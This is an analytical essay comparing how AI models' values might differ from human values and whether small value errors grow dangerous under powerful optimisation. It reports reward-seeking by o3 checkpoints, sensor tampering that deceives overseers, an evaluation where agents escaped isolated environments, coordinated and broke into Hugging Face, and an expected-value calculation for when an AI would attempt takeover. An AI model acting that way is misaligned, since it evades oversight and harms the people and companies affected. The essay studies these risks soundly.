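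Developers can look inside an AI system, which parents can't do with a child, and this should help them find such biases. But reading a model's written reasoning is not enough. The o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but acted to please it in 39–42%. Looking at the network's internal activity may catch more, though Marks and colleagues warn that the parts researchers can currently interpret may be mostly those left over from pretraining. If so, a habit a model first acquires from reward would be harder to find.

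### One run, many copies

Each person grows up once, so the quirks of one upbringing affect one person. A developer may train a model once and then run a great many copies of it. If N people with independent quirks make a decision by averaging their views, the typical error of the decision is

√(bias² + variance/N).

When N copies of one model have the same values, the typical error of their average is √(bias² + variance), however many copies there are. With no bias and a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical error is 0.03 for the average of 100 people whose values vary independently, and 0.3 for 100 copies. Differences between possible training runs therefore act like bias once a developer has chosen one run to copy, because every copy deviates in the same way.

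Copying also makes rare failures more dangerous. Among the 512 maze agents, one skilled agent strongly preferred a gem to the intended line. Had the researchers trained one agent and copied it 512 times, there would have been about a 1 in 512 chance that every copy had that preference. The expected number of agents with that preference is the same either way, but a society that can cope with one may not cope with 512. But a developer can test an agent at length before copying it and discard it if something is wrong.

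*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses what happens when all copies face the same uncertainty. In each generation of its example, the environment rewards either finishing the task (80% probability) or following a rule of conduct (20%). Copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce, and the others disappear. An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does that, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Such a population has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving ten generations.

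If a share q of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves c copies, the population's long-run growth rate is

log c + 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = 0.8. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but with c = 2 the population grows by about 21% per generation in the long run. Some variation among copies can therefore be useful when nobody knows which action is right. The exact 80:20 division depends on the example's all-or-nothing outcomes, and where people never reward breaking a rule, the best share of rule-breakers is zero.

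Real copies don't always act alike, because their word choice is partly random and they meet different situations. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, discovered they could all reach the same internal software registry. They used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while around 500 did not. Because the agents were in contact, neither common training alone nor independent quirks can explain what the 700 did.

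### Raising a model like a child

Some researchers respond to these differences by trying to make AI training more like an upbringing. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object that developers usually teach a model nearly everything it knows before adding the desired values. This leaves the values shallow, so users can get around them with a clever prompt and later fine-tuning can accidentally damage them.

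One proposal is to rewrite the pretraining text so that a single "I" experiences all of it. The text of *Moby Dick* would be framed as something "I" am reading today. The model would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Lessons would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The hope is that the model's knowledge and values would be so closely connected that nobody could easily remove the values and keep the knowledge.

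Some evidence supports starting early. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave correspondingly better or worse.

But Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, and their plan leaves out the inborn part of human development. Grandfathers' lessons work on children who already want company and approval, while a model can learn to predict a story about a grandson without wanting either. The plan also requires existing models to rewrite enormous amounts of text. Aydin and colleagues think this is safe because nobody would be trying to corrupt the teacher model while it worked. That addresses attacks but not bias. If the teacher's values are slightly wrong, a student model trained on the rewritten text will learn the same error, and the developers will have made it harder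 to correct.

Brennan and colleagues let the learner keep adjusting. It counts how often people have rewarded each action in each kind of situation and chooses actions in proportion to those counts, which they call socialization. Suppose people have rewarded it 1,000 times for following a rule and never for breaking it, and developers then train it in an environment that rewards only finished tasks. The learner breaks the rule 10% of the time after about 111 rewarded violations, and more than half the time after about 1,000. If it remembers only its last 100 experiences, those figures fall to about 10 and 50, however long people spent socializing it.

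Experiments with small neural networks also suggest that memory matters, though Brennan and colleagues don't claim that the same holds for deployed language models. Their learner adopts whatever its environment rewards, so bad or manipulated feedback would socialize it as effectively as good feedback. Developers could build in an absolute prohibition, which later training can't undo in Brennan and colleagues' model. That is safer when a single violation would be disastrous, but the learner can't discover from experience that a prohibition is mistaken.

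## How much difference in values would matter

How far apart values can safely be depends on what the people or systems that hold them have the power to do. Twin studies and repeated training runs measure only how far apart the values are. Two neighbours who disagree about the purpose of human life can live next to each other for forty years, but their disagreement would matter much more if one of them could rearrange the world.

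### Human values as a region

Grace argues that an AI system's values don't have to be exactly right, because people's values differ too and would probably still differ after any amount of reflection. If every possible set of values is a point in a space, human values fill a region of it. If an AI system's values are inside that region, letting them determine the long-run future should be no worse for you, on average, than letting another person's values determine it. Even one person's values may fill a region, since the conclusions you reached after long reflection might depend on how the reflection happened to go.

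This comparison is between AI and other people, not between AI and an ideal. Grace accepts that you could still lose a great deal if you had expected to influence a small part of the future, and a future shaped by your values would be vastly better than one shaped by someone else's. But she says your problem would then be more general than AI.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher made the same comparison for a real model, considering what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after an idealised process of reflection. The researcher called the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude. One critic replied that the model had come no more than a millionth of the way. The two disagreed about what Claude 3 Opus would want if it had far more options, which nobody has observed, rather than about how it behaves now.

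Even if AI errors are as small as the differences between people, as Grace infers, they may fall outside the region of human values, which is much wider in some directions than in others. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, people's views on property tax have a standard deviation of 2, and their views on whether killing is acceptable have a standard deviation of 0.1. An AI system that misses the human average by 1 point on each would be unremarkable on tax but ten standard deviations from the average on killing. To stay inside the region, AI errors would have to resemble human differences in direction as well as size.

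### Agreement that runs out

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander explains why people may agree less than they seem to. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, Scandinavian countries rank happiest if researchers ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries if they ask about positive emotion, and African countries if they ask how meaningful life feels.

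A child might learn the word "happy" by hearing that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and a prisoner in chronic pain isn't. Both examples fit every definition she might form, so they don't determine which definition she learns, just as a yellow line didn't determine whether the maze agents would look for red or green. She and her friends can use the word for years without discovering that they mean slightly different things by it.

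Alexander thinks people learn morality from similarly easy cases. He compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a route as far as West Oakland and then split up, with some ending on opposite sides of the map. AI Impacts gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, each might create a future that the other would regard as a catastrophe. The utilitarian might replace people with efficient machinery for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God.

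Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers a reason for the split. People with very different aims all want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both vote for a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the first may favour a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, but the second would consider that a poor life.

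Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that value is "fragile", meaning that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing to people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for this uses no premise specific to AI. If two sets of values match only across a limited range of familiar options, a search through a much larger range may find an option that is best by one set and worthless by the other. That should apply to the values of two people as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar brains, habits of thought and even friends, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty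 it of anything that could suffer.

Carlsmith argues that anyone who uses the fragility argument against AI should explain why it doesn't apply to people too. He still expects that a great many people would make a far better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips.

People might come to agree if they thought for long enough. AI Impacts lists this as a counterargument to its own case, but Forethought doubts it, because people have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after much more. Small differences could grow with further reflection, just as two people who set off from one spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after 10 metres and almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. This comparison assumes that nothing brings them back together. A good argument might, but people who start with different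 values may disagree about which arguments are good.

### When a small error stays small

Alexander's first example, which concerns grip strength, suggests that a small difference in values need not become dangerous as power grows. Suppose two people score options by their own standards, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the scores correlate at 0.9. If the first person picks their favourite of 1,000 options, it will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average for them and 2.9 for the second person. With a million options, the figures are 4.9 and 4.4. The second person loses slightly more by not choosing for themselves, but is still better off than with 1,000 options. Alexander himself doubts that the comparison with grip strength holds for morality, because a religious believer would not consider a universe of drugged rats second best.

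Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace in 2022, concede a more general point in her favour. Let U(s) be how good an outcome s is by our standards and U′(s) how good it is by the AI's, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let s* be the best outcome for us and s′ the one the AI chooses. Then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε, because the two scores for s′ differ by at most ε

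U′(s′) ≥ U′(s*), because the AI prefers s′

U′(s*) ≥ U(s*) − ε, because the two scores for s* differ by at most ε.

Together these give

U(s′) ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

If the best outcome is worth 100 to us and the AI's scores are never wrong by more than 1 point, we end up with an outcome worth at least 98. We could lose the full 2 points if the AI gives 99 both to the outcome worth 100 and to one worth 98, because it may then choose the second. We can't lose more than that, however many outcomes the AI can choose from and however hard it searches.

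A similar bound holds if the error can grow in proportion to an outcome's value. If all outcomes have positive value and the AI's scores are always within 5% of ours, we get at least 0.95/1.05, or about 90%, of the best possible value. So for extreme optimisation to turn a difference in values into a disaster, the difference has to be large somewhere, even if it is small in every case anyone has looked at.

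Yudkowsky's best-known example involves a large difference in values. He imagines an AI that has nearly all of our values but no dislike of boredom, and so might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when someone deletes an entire component of human values. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out noses. She can't think of a utility function that is close enough to a human one to come out of training but would still be disastrous.

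Whether slight errors are harmless depends partly on how the components of the future's value combine. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests treating that value as a product of many factors. The table applies this to a future with ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Scores on the ten factors | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| All 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
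| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Very small errors reduce the future's value fairly little here, as Grace expects. But if every factor is 10% short, the future loses about two thirds of its value, even though no factor is missing and none would look alarming on its own.

### Errors where nobody can check

Jenner and Treutlein accept the 2ε bound but don't expect it to apply. They worry about an AI whose values are nearly perfect in situations people can easily judge and completely wrong in others. Their example is an AI that tampers with every sensor its owners rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If people reward what looks good to them, they will reward the tampering too.

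Average error is a poor guide to danger. Suppose an AI scores a million options, the best of which is worth 100. It gives one worthless option a score of 200 and scores the rest correctly, so its average error is 0.0002 points. If it considers 1,000 options at random, it has a 0.1% chance of coming across the bad one. A more capable AI that makes the same error but can consider all million options is certain to choose the bad one and end up with nothing of value.

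This is also their answer to Grace's inference from human variation. They think people's values differ in roughly the way the bound describes, a little everywhere, since everyone would presumably object to the tampered sensors if they knew about them. An AI that learned from people's approval might not object. Its errors would then be of a different kind from the differences between people, so the size of those differences would not be evidence about the size of its errors. The extra training data that Grace counts on wouldn't help if it were more of the same, because people who didn't know about the tampering would approve every time.

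They reply similarly about faces. A program can produce typical faces just by imitating the photographs it has seen. To do better than any human example, a developer would have to search for whatever image a face-recognising program scores highest, and that image is not a face.

Jenner and Treutlein's account of AI errors is more convincing than their account of people. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would accept a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, with no contact with reality. Such a life is uncomfortably close to a world in which all the sensors show that things are going well. People probably do share an objection to being deceived against their will, but their values may differ greatly on what to do with very great power, in the way that worries Jenner and Treutlein.

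None of the human studies can settle this, because their standard deviations average over the questions researchers asked, while the bound depends on the largest difference over everything an agent could bring about. Two people could give identical answers to a questionnaire about abortion, taxes and respect for authority and still want opposite outcomes on matters it doesn't cover, such as what should happen to a galaxy.

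### Selecting the best of a thousand

Quintin Pope, one of the developers of shard theory, infers from human variation that modest changes to whatever makes people caring could make them much more caring. Some people care about others far more than average, and finding the most caring person among 1,024 takes only ten bits of selection, since it means halving the group ten times. By contrast, nobody can fly by flapping their arms, so choosing the best of 1,000 people would achieve nothing. If caring about others were equally hard to improve, people should hardly vary in it.

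If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. But picking out that person requires a way to measure caring. If a test correlates with real caring at r, a person who scores t standard deviations above average on the test will on average be only r × t standard deviations above average in caring. The table compares a perfect test with one that correlates at 0.5.

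| Number of candidates | Bits of selection | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Even with the weaker test, the top scorer among 1,000 would be more caring than about 95% of people. The second ten bits of selection add only half as much as the first ten.

A developer can use the spread between training runs to reduce the bias they share, by testing the runs and keeping the best one. Suppose the intended value lies 1 point above the average run, and runs have a standard deviation of 0.3. With a perfect test, the best of ten runs will be about 0.46 points closer to the target than the average run, and the best of 1,000 will almost reach it. With a weaker test, the gains are about half as large, at 0.23 and 0.49 points. Nobody trains a large model 1,000 times,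 but a developer could make many cheaper versions by repeating only the fine-tuning, though the spread would probably be smaller.

Pope's argument has two limits. First, variation helps only if some of the candidates are already good. One reader of the exchange noted that minds drawn at random from all possible minds would vary far more than people do, yet hardly any would care about anyone. Groups of people include good candidates mostly because the average person is fairly decent. Second, selection picks from traits that already exist, while training has to produce them. A participant in a related debate pointed out that choosing among a handful of a language model's attempts can give much more coherent text, but that turning GPT-2 into GPT-3 cost millions of dollars.

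The test may also fail when a developer chooses from many candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has learned to get a perfect score without having the trait, and would therefore be chosen if included. The chance of including such a candidate is 1% with ten candidates and 63% with 1,000. If models have learned to please their graders, as the late o3 checkpoint had, this kind of selection would do more harm than good.

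### What a balance of power hides

People rarely find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. Grace observes that even particularly evil people mostly don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Ordinary incentives can therefore keep in line a range of values that includes human values and extends beyond them. She adds that this range is probably smaller for more capable creatures, such as advanced AI systems.

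Incentives can hide large differences in values. Suppose Anna and Ben will each break a promise if they gain more by it than the expected punishment plus the guilt they would feel. The gain is 5, and the guilt is 8 for Anna and 1 for Ben. If there is a 50% chance of a punishment of 20, the expected punishment is 10, so both keep their promises and nobody could tell them apart by watching them. If the chance of punishment falls below 20%, Ben starts breaking his promises, but Anna keeps hers even if the chance falls to zero.

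Incentives can change what people profess as well as what they do. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Some of the agreement found in surveys may also come from incentives.

One of Carlsmith's readers objected that if it were bad for you whenever someone with different values gained power, every birth would be bad for you, yet a growing population has mostly made people richer. Even a completely selfish baker will sell you bread. Another reader answered that trade also relies on most people behaving decently when they could get away with cheating, and that the roughly 1% without such scruples already do a lot of harm. Both points suggest that people can tolerate very different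 values in others as long as nobody has much more power than the rest and most people have at least a little goodwill.

If slightly different values make an AI's ideal future worthless to us, our ideal future may also be worthless to the AI, which affects whether it would try to seize control. Suppose it values a world it controls at 100, a failed attempt to seize control at 0, and a world that people run at h. Leaving aside any scruples about the attempt itself, it expects to gain by trying if its chance of success is above h%. If h is 99, it needs a chance above 99%, but if h is 10, any chance above 10% is enough. Closer values therefore make an attempt less likely while people can still resist. If success is almost guaranteed, though, Carlsmith notes that even an AI with very similar values could have a reason to take over, to gain the last 1%.

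A powerful agent might also care a little about what others want, which another of Carlsmith's readers thought could keep the extremes from coming apart. How well this works depends on how the agent values additional resources. Suppose it gives 99% of its concern to its own projects and 1% to ours, and divides the world's resources between them. If each extra unit is worth as much as the last, it does best by keeping everything. If extra units are worth less and less, so that value grows with the logarithm of resources, it maximises

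0.99 log x + 0.01 log(1 − x),

where x is the share it keeps. The best choice is x = 0.99, which leaves us 1%. One per cent of a galaxy might satisfy most of what people want, so a very large difference in values could be tolerable in the second case and fatal in the first.

Agents that don't care about one another at all can still bargain. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a very good future is partial agreement combined with trade or compromise, if such a future is as hard to reach as it believes. But each side needs something to offer, and Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become so much more capable than people that they could bargain with one another and leave us out.
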